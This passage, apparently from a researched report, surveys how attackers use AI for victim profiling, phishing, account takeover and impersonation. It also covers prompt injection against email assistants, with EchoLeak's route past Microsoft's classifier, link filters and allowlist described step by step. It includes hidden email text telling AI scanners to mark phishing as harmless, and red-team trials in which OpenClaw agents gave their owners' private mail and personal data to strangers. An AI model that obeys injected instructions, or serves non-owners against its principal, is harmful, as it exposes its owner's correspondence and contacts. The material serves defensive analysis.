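The operators in Anthropic's cases knew from the start which people or communities interested them, whereas a criminal tool called Volta-Autodoxer steals data first and can then profile the victim. *Appraisal by AI*, a Cisco Talos report (Fetterman, 2026), describes it as a Windows program that steals passwords, payment details, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions. An optional stage then compiles what the stolen data revealed about the computer's owner, such as their employer and home address, and sends it to a commercial language model with instructions to rank the victim's valuables by likely profit and assess the victim's security habits. If the model refuses, the malware tries another.

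Volta also uses stolen sessions to gather more information before the model does its ranking. It searches the victim's Gmail for purchase receipts to confirm their home address, and it retrieves their food delivery orders. In *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026), Fetterman says this further search is what distinguishes Volta from ordinary infostealers.

Volta's users are probably ordinary thieves, since the ranking is by monetary value and the haul includes gaming accounts. But such a tool lets an attacker rob people indiscriminately and have a model pick out the valuable victims afterwards. A file that lists a victim's employer could also reveal that the victim is a journalist or an executive, although Fetterman describes no such use.

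### Experiments with AI-researched phishing

An attacker who has a file on someone still has to persuade somebody to do something. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether having AI research the target helps with this. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists, mainly at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants at random into four groups. One group received an ordinary phishing email, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a personal message, with human help in one of the groups. The researchers measured whether recipients clicked a link.

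The automated emails and the experts' emails both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for the ordinary email. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of participants, and the models never refused to do it. The journal version by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, gives the same click rates.

Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored its message to each person, so the experiment doesn't show that AI does as well as a human who has researched a particular target.

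*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap with a much larger field test, which sent simulated phishing to 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training. Given only an employee's email address, the software searched the web, wrote a profile and composed a message, all with small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. For 100 employees, a senior researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

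| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% human-written, 3.7% AI-written |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by human experts | 54%, one email for the group | 24.2%, one email per person |
| AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

The lower rates in the university test are unsurprising because the staff had security training and a warning that phishing emails were coming. The human with seven minutes per target did much better than the software, but the software's emails cost only about $0.03 each, and its models were far weaker than the best available in late 2026. *AI Goes Phishing*, a release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, also predicts higher click rates with stronger models and unprepared recipients.

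Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails did not. About 600 recipients of generic emails did have such information, and they clicked more often than the other generic recipients, at rates between 3.3% and 7.6% depending on the subgroup. Compared with these 600, people who received personalised emails clicked about one and a half to two times as often. This estimate is also rough because the subgroups were small.

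Employees with the longest public profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with 12.7% for those with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium-length ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models strayed from the facts when given many of them, which made the messages vaguer. People with long public records may also be more wary. This is mildly reassuring for most politicians and executives, who have such records, at least where the attacker uses small models and no human editor.

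Two smaller studies asked people to judge emails instead of sending them unannounced phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on public social media posts more realistic than a set of real phishing emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied the details more systematically. It showed 180 working adults in the United States emails that mentioned only their workplace, then added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each step raised the odds that participants would say they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least to the most detailed emails. The participants knew the emails were simulated and might act differently in practice, but their explanations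 are still informative. They said that correct details about their work made an email credible, while wrong or vague details made it look fake.

### What a mailbox adds to a file

The operators and researchers described so far worked mostly from public or semi-public material, such as social media posts, staff pages and large group chats. A mailbox holds much that never appears there, including current projects, travel plans, money troubles and the names of people the owner trusts. An assistant's persistent memory may hold some of the same facts, already condensed, along with things the owner told only the assistant. Together, the two would probably make a fuller profile than public sources can, but this is an inference, since none of the phishing experiments gave the attacker access to either.

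Some evidence also suggests that mailboxes and message archives are useful to attackers. Volta's developers evidently thought an inbox was worth searching even after the malware had emptied the rest of the computer. In another of Anthropic's cases, operators who impersonated an activist on Telegram used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The details that Francia and colleagues added last, a colleague's name and a shared project, are hard to find on a public website but appear in almost any working mailbox.

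More material would not necessarily produce better phishing, given the results for the longest profiles in the university test. But for surveillance, the file itself is valuable. The operator in the Syrian case wanted to know who needed money and who had relatives in Xinjiang, and had to infer it from group chats. Private correspondence would often state such things outright. A personal agent with read rights can already search and summarise that correspondence, so anyone who steers the agent or takes over the account it runs on may be able to obtain the file without compiling it themselves.

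## Taking over a person's mail and chats, and speaking as them

An attacker can learn from a file on someone whom that person trusts, and with access to the person's accounts can also read those contacts' messages and reply in the person's name. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two such operations. In one, spies linked to Russia copied mail and chats in bulk. In the other, people linked to an Iranian opposition group used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist in conversations. Both groups used their own AI rather than steering a victim's agent, so the cases are direct evidence of what attackers do with access to read and send messages, but only indirect evidence about personal agents.

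### Mail and chats taken from Ukrainian targets

Anthropic calls the Russian operation GTG-20006. It targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, particularly military intelligence, as well as diplomats, defence organisations and individuals connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the operators had attacked, scouted or planned to attack.

The operators took over WhatsApp accounts, exported Russian and Ukrainian conversations in bulk, and set up their software so that victims would not notice anyone reading. They targeted at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials in this way, though Anthropic doesn't say what they obtained from them. Former officials are attractive targets because many stay in touch with people in office, and they have probably lost some of the protection that came with the job.

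The operators also took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. Anthropic also mentions bulk exports of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components, but does not make clear whether they are among the eight. The group appeared particularly interested in control and vision software for military drones. It stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

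Some victims were hotel guests. The operators broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft (2026) found compromised networks in several countries. It also cites ReliaQuest, a security company that saw the same activity at conference centres and judged that the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts. The intended victims therefore probably included executives, even those with no role in the war.

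According to Anthropic, the operators used AI for much of the work: compiling target lists from public sources, building and running their phishing platform, carrying out parts of the break-ins, and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered it until it went undetected. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage unattended. People chose each target, reviewed what the AI brought back, and adjusted its standing instructions when the results weren't good enough.

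The sorting may matter most to the people whose messages were in the stolen mail. Reading a stolen mailbox used to require an analyst who knew the language, so a group with hundreds of gigabytes might have left most of it unread. If a model can go through all of it, the attackers are more likely to notice minor correspondents.

Anthropic reports that the group exported mail and chats, but mentions no messages sent in the victims' names. This would make sense for a spy service, because a message the victim didn't write could reveal that someone else was in the account. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that an Iranian group had targeted its staff and obtained login details. Sophos' *COBALT ILLUSION masquerades as Atlantic Council employee* reports that the group then exported email, files and contacts, which it notes could be used to phish people who had been in touch with the first victim.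 Star Blizzard did write to victims' contacts from the victims' own accounts, so attackers who can both read and send mail sometimes do both.

### Who was behind GTG-20006

Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft attributes the hotel campaign to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, based on technical overlaps and similar victims. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard as a whole to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the group is also known as APT29. Google tentatively linked the man who deceived Keir Giles to the same group.

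The two companies' findings support each other, but they aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation. Investigators have long treated sophisticated hacking as a sign of a state, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, but Anthropic thinks AI has made that sign unreliable. The choice of victims is better evidence of a state's involvement here, because few criminals would want the chats of former Ukrainian officials as well as the mail of a prosecutor's office and a military school.

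### An AI agent in an activist's place

In GTG-84006, the attackers impersonated their victim, an activist. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The impersonators were therefore opponents of the Iranian government, although security advice for Iranian activists usually focuses on threats from the government.

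The operators shared a platform of AI agents that ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files. They had an agent read roughly 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. They told the agent, in Persian, that it was now him, then used it for live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

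Anthropic says the operators had the agent "clone" the activist's personal Telegram account, which could mean that they made a lookalike or that they controlled the real one. A reference elsewhere to "impersonation accounts", in the plural, fits lookalikes slightly better. A contact could in principle have compared a lookalike with the real account, so the deception would have succeeded because the writing was convincing or nobody checked. If the operators controlled the real account, contacts would have had no other account to compare it with. Anthropic doesn't say how the operators knew who the activist's contacts were.

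The operators analysed about 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If those people account for most of the archive, they exchanged at least several hundred messages each, on average, with the impostor. The man who deceived Giles needed a little over ten exchanges. The same operation also scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Scraping collects only what people have already written, but an impostor with send rights can also ask questions. The answers can include private information that was never in the mailbox, because a contact may tell a friend things that they would not post.

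The operators also invented a breaking news story and had the headline sent to over 30 of the contacts at once. Anthropic reports no effect from it. It rates the whole operation at two on a six-level scale of reach, because the content spread only through the network's own media and accounts. Reach is a sensible measure for propaganda but a poor one for impersonation, because thirty people who know and trust an activist may act on a false report that thousands of strangers would ignore.

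People closely supervised the wider operation. A committee approved material, and correctors passed it to managers for review. However, the agents' memory files let them produce content without someone directing every session. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone approved the individual chat messages.

The operators regularly referred to the MEK's leadership in their communications, and at least four of them work for official NCRI media. However, they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic concludes that central direction is likely but can't verify how much there was. There is good evidence that people employed by the movement's media took part, but weaker evidence that its leaders ordered the impersonation.

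Coverage of the case has become part of Iranian exile politics. In *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations*, published on the MEK-sympathetic Iran News Update, Aslani (2026) objects that allegations against the opposition can overshadow what the Iranian government does. This objection is about emphasis, and it would not clear the operators even if it were fair. Mina (2026) objects more usefully in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that an AI company can watch an operation being prepared but can't settle every question about who was responsible or what effect it had.

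### Imitating Marco Rubio from outside his accounts

An impostor can speak as someone without getting into their accounts. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about someone who had imitated Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. In mid-June the impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address. Using AI to copy Rubio's voice and writing style, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to the cable, the impostor was probably trying to obtain information or access to accounts. American officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

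The voice may have been good, but the message came from a new account, which gave recipients a reason to check with Rubio's office if they already had a number or address for it. If the message had come from an account Rubio had used before, it would have appeared beneath his real messages, and recipients would have had much less reason to check.

Impostors outside an account can also leave traces that give them away. Mina describes an Iranian operation, exposed by OpenAI, that placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven journalists who did not exist. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but transparency information on his social media accounts pointed to activity in Iran. A Florida weekly still published his column without checking who he was, because it came through an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. A trusted channel can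 thus make people skip an easy check, and a friend's real account is among the most trusted channels.

### One post from the SEC's account

Some attacks need no conversation. On 9 January 2024 someone used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, which it had not yet done. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000. The agency's chair, Gary Gensler, corrected the claim on his own account only about 15 minutes later, and the price then fell by more than $2,000.

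The attackers got into the SEC's X account by taking over the phone number connected to it. The account also lacked a second login step, because SEC staff had asked X to disable it six months earlier when they had trouble signing in. In May 2025 a court sentenced one participant, Eric Council Jr., to 14 months in prison.

The attack required no AI and hardly any skill in imitation, since official announcements sound much alike. It worked because the account was genuine and investors were expecting the news. The SEC did approve the funds the next day. A false post from a chief executive's account would probably move prices less, because the false SEC post announced a decision that only the SEC could make.

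| Case | Account the attacker used | Who received messages or posts | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marco Rubio, 2025 | A new Signal account | At least five senior politicians | The attempts failed |
| SEC, 2024 | The agency's real X account | The public | Bitcoin rose by over $1,000, then fell by over $2,000 |
| Iranian activist, GTG-84006 | A "clone" of his Telegram account, possibly a lookalike | His contacts in Iran; over 30 received a false headline | Contacts apparently deceived; further harm unknown |
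| Ukrainian targets, GTG-20006 | The victims' real mail and WhatsApp accounts | None reported | Chats exported in bulk; mail taken from at least eight organisations |

### When the owner has already authorised an agent

A personal agent with permission to send or post can use its owner's real account, which the Rubio impostor could not do. The SEC case and Star Blizzard's messages from victims' mailboxes show what attackers can do with a real account after breaking in. An attacker who could steer the agent would not need to break in. Researchers have deceived agents that had working inboxes in experiments, but none of the attackers described above did this, so the rest of the comparison is partly inference.

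The agent may also be able to imitate its owner's writing. GTG-84006's operators had to collect thousands of posts before their agent could imitate the activist, and public posts are only a rough guide to how someone talks to friends. An agent that can read sent mail has better material, including how the owner addresses a particular colleague, which jokes they share and what they last discussed. Its persistent memory may also hold the owner's preferences about tone. An attacker would then need to supply only the content of a message, and the agent would write it in the owner's style, as it does every day. No published test shows how much more convincing these messages would be than ones in a style learned from public posts.

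Automated activity could also make misuse harder to notice. When the attacker used Giles's passwords, Google recorded a suspicious login attempt and locked the accounts. Providers can look for signs like an unfamiliar device or a sudden mass export. But an authorised agent connects in a way the owner has approved, and it may routinely read hundreds of messages. If it copies a few of them to the wrong place or writes to 30 contacts, this looks to the provider much like the agent's normal activity.

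The closest observed parallel is the theft of AI keys, the credentials that let software use a model at their owner's expense. Anthropic found that activity on a stolen key is attributed to the legitimate owner. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. These cases show that misuse can go unnoticed among legitimate automated activity for weeks. But those keys gave access to a model, not a mailbox, and a mail provider or the agent's vendor might well notice misuse that was missed in these cases.

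An owner may also find it harder to disown a message sent by their agent. Rubio's office could say that the Signal account wasn't his, and the SEC could say that someone had broken into its account. An owner whose agent has sent a false statement would have to explain that it came from the right account, through software they had chosen, but that they hadn't meant it. Contacts who know that the owner uses an agent might accept this, but they might also begin to doubt the owner's genuine messages. That would be a serious loss for a journalist whose sources rely on knowing who is writing.

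Steering someone else's agent still gives an attacker much less control than running their own. GTG-84006's operators wrote their agent's instructions, filled its memory and read the replies. An attacker who can only email the victim's agent controls none of this directly. To keep up a conversation lasting hundreds of messages, the attacker would have to influence the agent repeatedly and find a way to see the answers, while the owner could check the sent folder at any time. Sending a false headline to 30 contacts or publishing a post requires the agent to go wrong only once. Brief control of an agent is therefore more likely to lead to something like the SEC post than to a long impersonation, unless the attacker can also change the agent's memory or take over the account it runs on.

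## Emails that carry hidden instructions for an assistant

An outsider can attempt prompt injection on someone's personal agent by sending an email. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could extract private data from a widely used assistant. By autumn 2026 criminals were trying related methods on office workers, though there is little evidence that the criminals have gained anything.

### EchoLeak

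Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using mail and other company material that its user is allowed to see. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that an email from a stranger could make Copilot send some of this material to the attacker. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is registered as CVE-2025-32711.

EchoLeak was zero-click in that the victim didn't have to open the email or do anything careless, though they did have to use Copilot. As Willison explains, the researchers wrote the email so that Copilot would probably retrieve it when the user later asked an ordinary question about work. Copilot then treated the text as instructions, picked out sensitive information from the other material in its context, and sent it to an outside server. The researchers could also stop Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer.

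*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past all of Microsoft's several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the attack email read like an ordinary message between people. Copilot also blocked links and images leading to outside servers, but its filters missed some less common ways of writing them. Finally, Copilot could load content only from approved sites. That list was broad and included a Microsoft service that would forward requests to unapproved servers.

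Adding more defences like these makes a successful attack harder to find, but helps much less once someone has found one. If three barriers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. That calculation holds only for an attacker who guesses. One who can study the barriers may find a gap in each and combine the gaps in one email, as Aim Labs did, and that email can then work repeatedly.

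Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters, as well as controls that don't rely on recognising a malicious message. One such control is provenance-based access, which limits what the assistant may do after reading a text, based on where the text came from. A stranger's email could not then trigger a search of internal files, however innocent its wording.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores reflect how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow, not whether anyone has used it. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and it was well placed to look because Copilot runs on its own systems. Victims,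 though, would have been unlikely to notice an attack if Copilot's answers never mentioned the email.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link, but the data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak later achieved much the same result without a click.

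### ShadowLeak and SearchLeak

ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information from many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail, an email with hidden text could make it find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's website. ShadowLeak differed from EchoLeak in where the data left from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent made the request from OpenAI's side, so the theft might leave no record in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. Even an employer with a good security team could have missed it, and a freelance journalist would have had nothing to inspect.

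Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it about two months later, in early August. Each of the two Copilot flaws took about five months to fix. Only the companies and the research teams were supposed to know about the flaws during those months, but an attacker could have found them independently. There is no public evidence of ShadowLeak victims either.

SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw from June 2026, required one click on a link, so someone careful with links had some chance of avoiding it. It matters mainly because Copilot still had this kind of flaw a year after Microsoft closed EchoLeak and two years after the click-based flaw of 2024. Each fix closed a particular route of attack, but the model still had difficulty telling instructions from other text.

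### Hidden text meant for spam filters

Phishing emails often contain text that the recipient can't see. Most of it seems to be there to get the email past a filter rather than to inject prompts. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises findings by Barracuda, an email security company, about more than a million emails padded with hidden, harmless text. The padding makes a malicious message look more like ordinary mail. IT Brew describes one email that hid an Adidas newsletter and another that hid an entire romance novel.

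In September 2026 Microsoft described a high-volume email campaign that used invisible characters, a method known mainly from research on prompt injection. The attackers used the characters to break up financial words so that filters would not recognise the words. The emails contained no instructions for an assistant.

Other attackers do address an AI system, but usually one that checks mail for threats. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports on a false Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, with hidden text that told a model to classify the email as harmless. In another 2025 case, hidden text in a Gmail phishing campaign seemed designed to slow down an AI system's analysis. According to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, the researcher who found the text said he couldn't be certain of its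 purpose and that it might be noise or a false flag.

In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security, which sells email protection, wrote that almost all the prompt injection they were seeing in real attacks was meant to trick security tools. They contrasted this with "futuristic situations where agents click links on their own".

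An attacker who steers a personal agent can use the owner's access directly, whereas a phishing email that gets past a filter still has to fool a person. The million emails Barracuda counted are therefore a poor guide to the danger for people with agents. It is also unclear how well hidden text works on filters. "We did not see it work," one researcher told IT Brew, although he could imagine a case in which it would. Sublime Security says its effect depends on how rich the hidden text is and how many other warning signs the message contains.

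### Tools for sale

Some criminals had nonetheless been experimenting with assistants. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* reported in July 2025 that its analysts had found malicious prompts for AI assistants inside harmless-looking emails. A year later, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described a small market on closed criminal forums, where sellers offered tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month.

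Hidden instructions in calendar invitations may be the most relevant version of this attack for people at high risk. An invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings would then read the attacker's text. The attacker who sent Keir Giles a false invitation had to correspond with him for weeks, but an invitation written for his agent would not have needed to interest him.

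Proofpoint, which sells email security too, called these tools experimental and doubted that agents would process one of the PDF tricks as its maker intended. Attackers had changed their habits less than many security managers expected, and Proofpoint speculated that this was because deceiving people still works very well. That explanation fits the record of 2025 and 2026, when spies and fraudsters had considerable success without attacking anyone's agent.

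### Phishing aimed at both people and assistants

On 7 October 2026 Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The email showed the recipient a password-protected attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained hidden text intended to make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

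A recipient who sensibly ignored the message might therefore see it again as a recommendation from their own software. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, quotes a software developer, Apollo Raines, who thinks people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". This is plausible, but it is one developer's opinion. Arntz also notes that the hidden text may never reach the model, because some tools strip it out when they prepare an email for processing.

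In Barracuda's second example, which involved an invoice, the attacker wanted the assistant's summary to include a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would have sent the company's next payment to the attacker.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another invoice fraud, which Sublime Security observed on 22 October and reported four days later. The attackers sent invoices of around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. They posed as co-founders or chief executives of the recipient's own organisation, invented earlier replies to make the invoice look like part of a conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most of the recipients were financial controllers. Hidden text directed any agent that read the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an address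 at the same company, apparently to get the invoice to the people or software that handle payments.

Apart from the hidden text, Sublime's campaign is a familiar fraud. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails whose sender posed as the target companies' chief executives and asked accounts departments for almost $50,000. That sender also invented an email thread and an invoice, and relied on staff to believe them. Adding a hidden instruction to this kind of fraud takes almost no effort, and the attacker loses little if every agent ignores it. It does add some risk of detection, because hidden instructions were among the signs Sublime used to detect the emails.

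The attacks differ in the rights they need and in how much they leave to a person:

| Attack | What the attacker wanted the assistant to do | Rights needed | What a person still had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Send private data out | Read, plus any route out | Use Copilot as usual |
| Barracuda, first example | Present a phishing email as legitimate or urgent | Read | Open the attachment |
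| Barracuda, invoice | Add a false task to a summary | Read | Change the payment details |
| Sublime | Forward an invoice inside the company | Read and send | Approve the payment, unless software does it |

Both of Barracuda's examples work on an assistant that can only read and summarise, so withholding send rights doesn't protect the owner, though the owner still has to act and can refuse. Sublime's campaign needs send rights but moves no secrets out of the company, so blocking outgoing data would not stop it. Because the invoice comes from the controller's own mailbox, it might also appear to have been checked already. In both invoice cases, calling the supplier or the executive on a known number would still expose the fraud. No such check exists for stolen correspondence, which is usually what an attacker wants from a journalist or an activist.

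In Sublime's campaign, the attackers used executives' names without their knowledge and hoped to steer agents that belonged to finance staff. A chief executive who refuses to use an agent is no safer from this kind of fraud, because the exposure depends on what the company lets its financial controllers' agents do.

### Whether any agent obeyed

Neither Mascellino's account of the Barracuda findings nor Trent's account of Sublime's describes an agent that followed the hidden instructions. Barracuda didn't say how widespread its campaign was. Sublime tested the email it found on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised it and advised the user to report the message. None of these reactions is what the attackers wanted, although the models that included the hidden text in a summary had at least processed it.

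Proofpoint describes the same gap between attempts and results. It wrote that most reporting on prompt injection came from research and speculation rather than real attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that the technique was widely exploited. None of these reports describes an agent obeying such an email and thereby losing a known sum of money or a known file.

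All these companies sell defences, and frightening reports help them sell. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* is a sales page that also carries its latest research. Because a documented loss would help the companies sell, the absence of successful attacks from their reports is more informative than it would otherwise be. The evidence for attempted attacks is good, since the companies have the emails, but how common the attempts are is much less certain.

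Successful attacks could also go unnoticed. An email security company sees the message arrive but usually can't see what the recipient's assistant does afterwards. Microsoft, Google or OpenAI might be able to, if they looked for it. A company that paid a false invoice on an assistant's recommendation would probably report ordinary business email compromise, perhaps without learning that the email contained hidden text. The FBI's figures for that fraud would then include the loss without showing that hidden text had caused it.

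Attackers who send mail in bulk can also profit when very few attempts succeed. If a million emails carried a hidden instruction, one recipient in 100 used an agent able to carry it out, and one such agent in 200 (0.5%) obeyed, the attackers would steer 50 agents. These proportions are invented, but 0.5% is within the range that Choi and colleagues measured for prompt injection against the best defences. If each case occurred at a different company, the attack might not attract much attention.

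### No named journalist, activist or executive

The accounts of these flaws and campaigns include no named journalist, activist or executive whose agent an attacker steered by email. In other attacks, named victims such as Giles and Vladan Đokić lost control of a mailbox or phone through older methods. The closest cases among people at high risk are the executives impersonated by the fraudsters Sublime described, but those executives' own agents were not involved.

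This is better evidence about criminals than about spies. Bulk fraud leaves thousands of copies of an email for security companies to examine, while an email written for one dissident's assistant may exist only in that dissident's inbox. Citizen Lab could reconstruct the attack on Giles because he had the correspondence and knew that something had happened to his accounts. The target of an attack like EchoLeak would have no suspicious conversation to hand over and perhaps no warning from a provider. Investigators are used to finding spyware on phones, but to investigate an attack on an assistant, they would need the vendor's records of what it read and did.

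There are also good reasons to think such attacks on individuals are still rare. The flaws that researchers have published were each specific to one product, and vendors fixed them within months, so an attacker has to know which assistant the target uses and find a flaw that still works. A spy who can already deceive the target or buy access to the phone may not bother. For someone deciding today whether to connect a mailbox to an assistant, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are better evidence than the criminal campaigns, because they took the private correspondence an attacker would want from a reporter or a dissident, without the owner doing anything wrong.

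## Trials of OpenClaw agents with working inboxes

Microsoft stopped EchoLeak and OpenAI stopped ShadowLeak by fixing particular products. An agent can also do harm without a flaw in the product, by doing what a stranger asks. In 2026 researchers gave working inboxes to agents running on OpenClaw, which anyone can install, and tried to persuade the agents to misuse their access.

### What OpenClaw can reach

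The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025, under a different name. The software is free. Owners connect it to a language model of their choice and to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, then message it to give it tasks. It keeps its persistent memory in ordinary text files.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on its owner's computer, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone on the channels its owner has connected. By default it doesn't ask before running a command, which the developers call intentional. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," and warn that everyone who can message an agent shares the authority its owner gave it.

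OpenClaw's developers advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then to limit where it can act, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model. They don't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a login, a policy or the barrier that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. This is defensible because nobody can yet rule out prompt injection, but it leaves most of the protection to the owner. An executive with a security team may manage that, but a freelance journalist who installs OpenClaw on a laptop full of interview notes probably won't.

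MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, examined four OpenClaw incidents that researchers reported between 25 January and 3 February 2026. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet and could retrieve the logins for connected applications. MITRE noted that OpenClaw could delete files, use credentials and send data out without approval, and recommended requiring human approval for such actions. The Dutch data protection authority went further and told people not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data (The Hacker News, 2026).

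The developers have since fixed many problems. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the code and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that version 2026.8.1 fixes every flaw that needed fixing. But a code audit can't establish whether an agent will give its owner's mail to a persuasive stranger, because the code may be working as intended when that happens.

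### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had an email account, files, persistent memory and access to Discord, a group chat service where its owner and other people could write to it. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

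By default, OpenClaw can reach every file and saved login on a personal computer, so the team ran each agent on a separate virtual machine. There the agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, which was more freedom than the default settings then allowed. Several of the paper's eleven cases concern waste or malfunction. The cases that matter most to a person at high risk involve private mail, a false identity and a false accusation.

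The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, pressed it about a missing email, accused it of breaching privacy and said that time was short. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine emails that also didn't concern him. Such a list alone could seriously harm a reporter, because it shows who has been writing to them.

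An agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of an invented owner, where the team had placed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it, along with the bank account number and medical details, when the same person asked for the whole email. The refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded, not on what information Jarvis would disclose. When the researcher asked Jarvis to check its work, it produced a longer list of emails, including an exchange that contained another person's secret.

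When a researcher asked an agent called Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, the agent treated the request as suspicious and declined, but revealed the owner's private email address while doing so.

### A false owner and a false accusation

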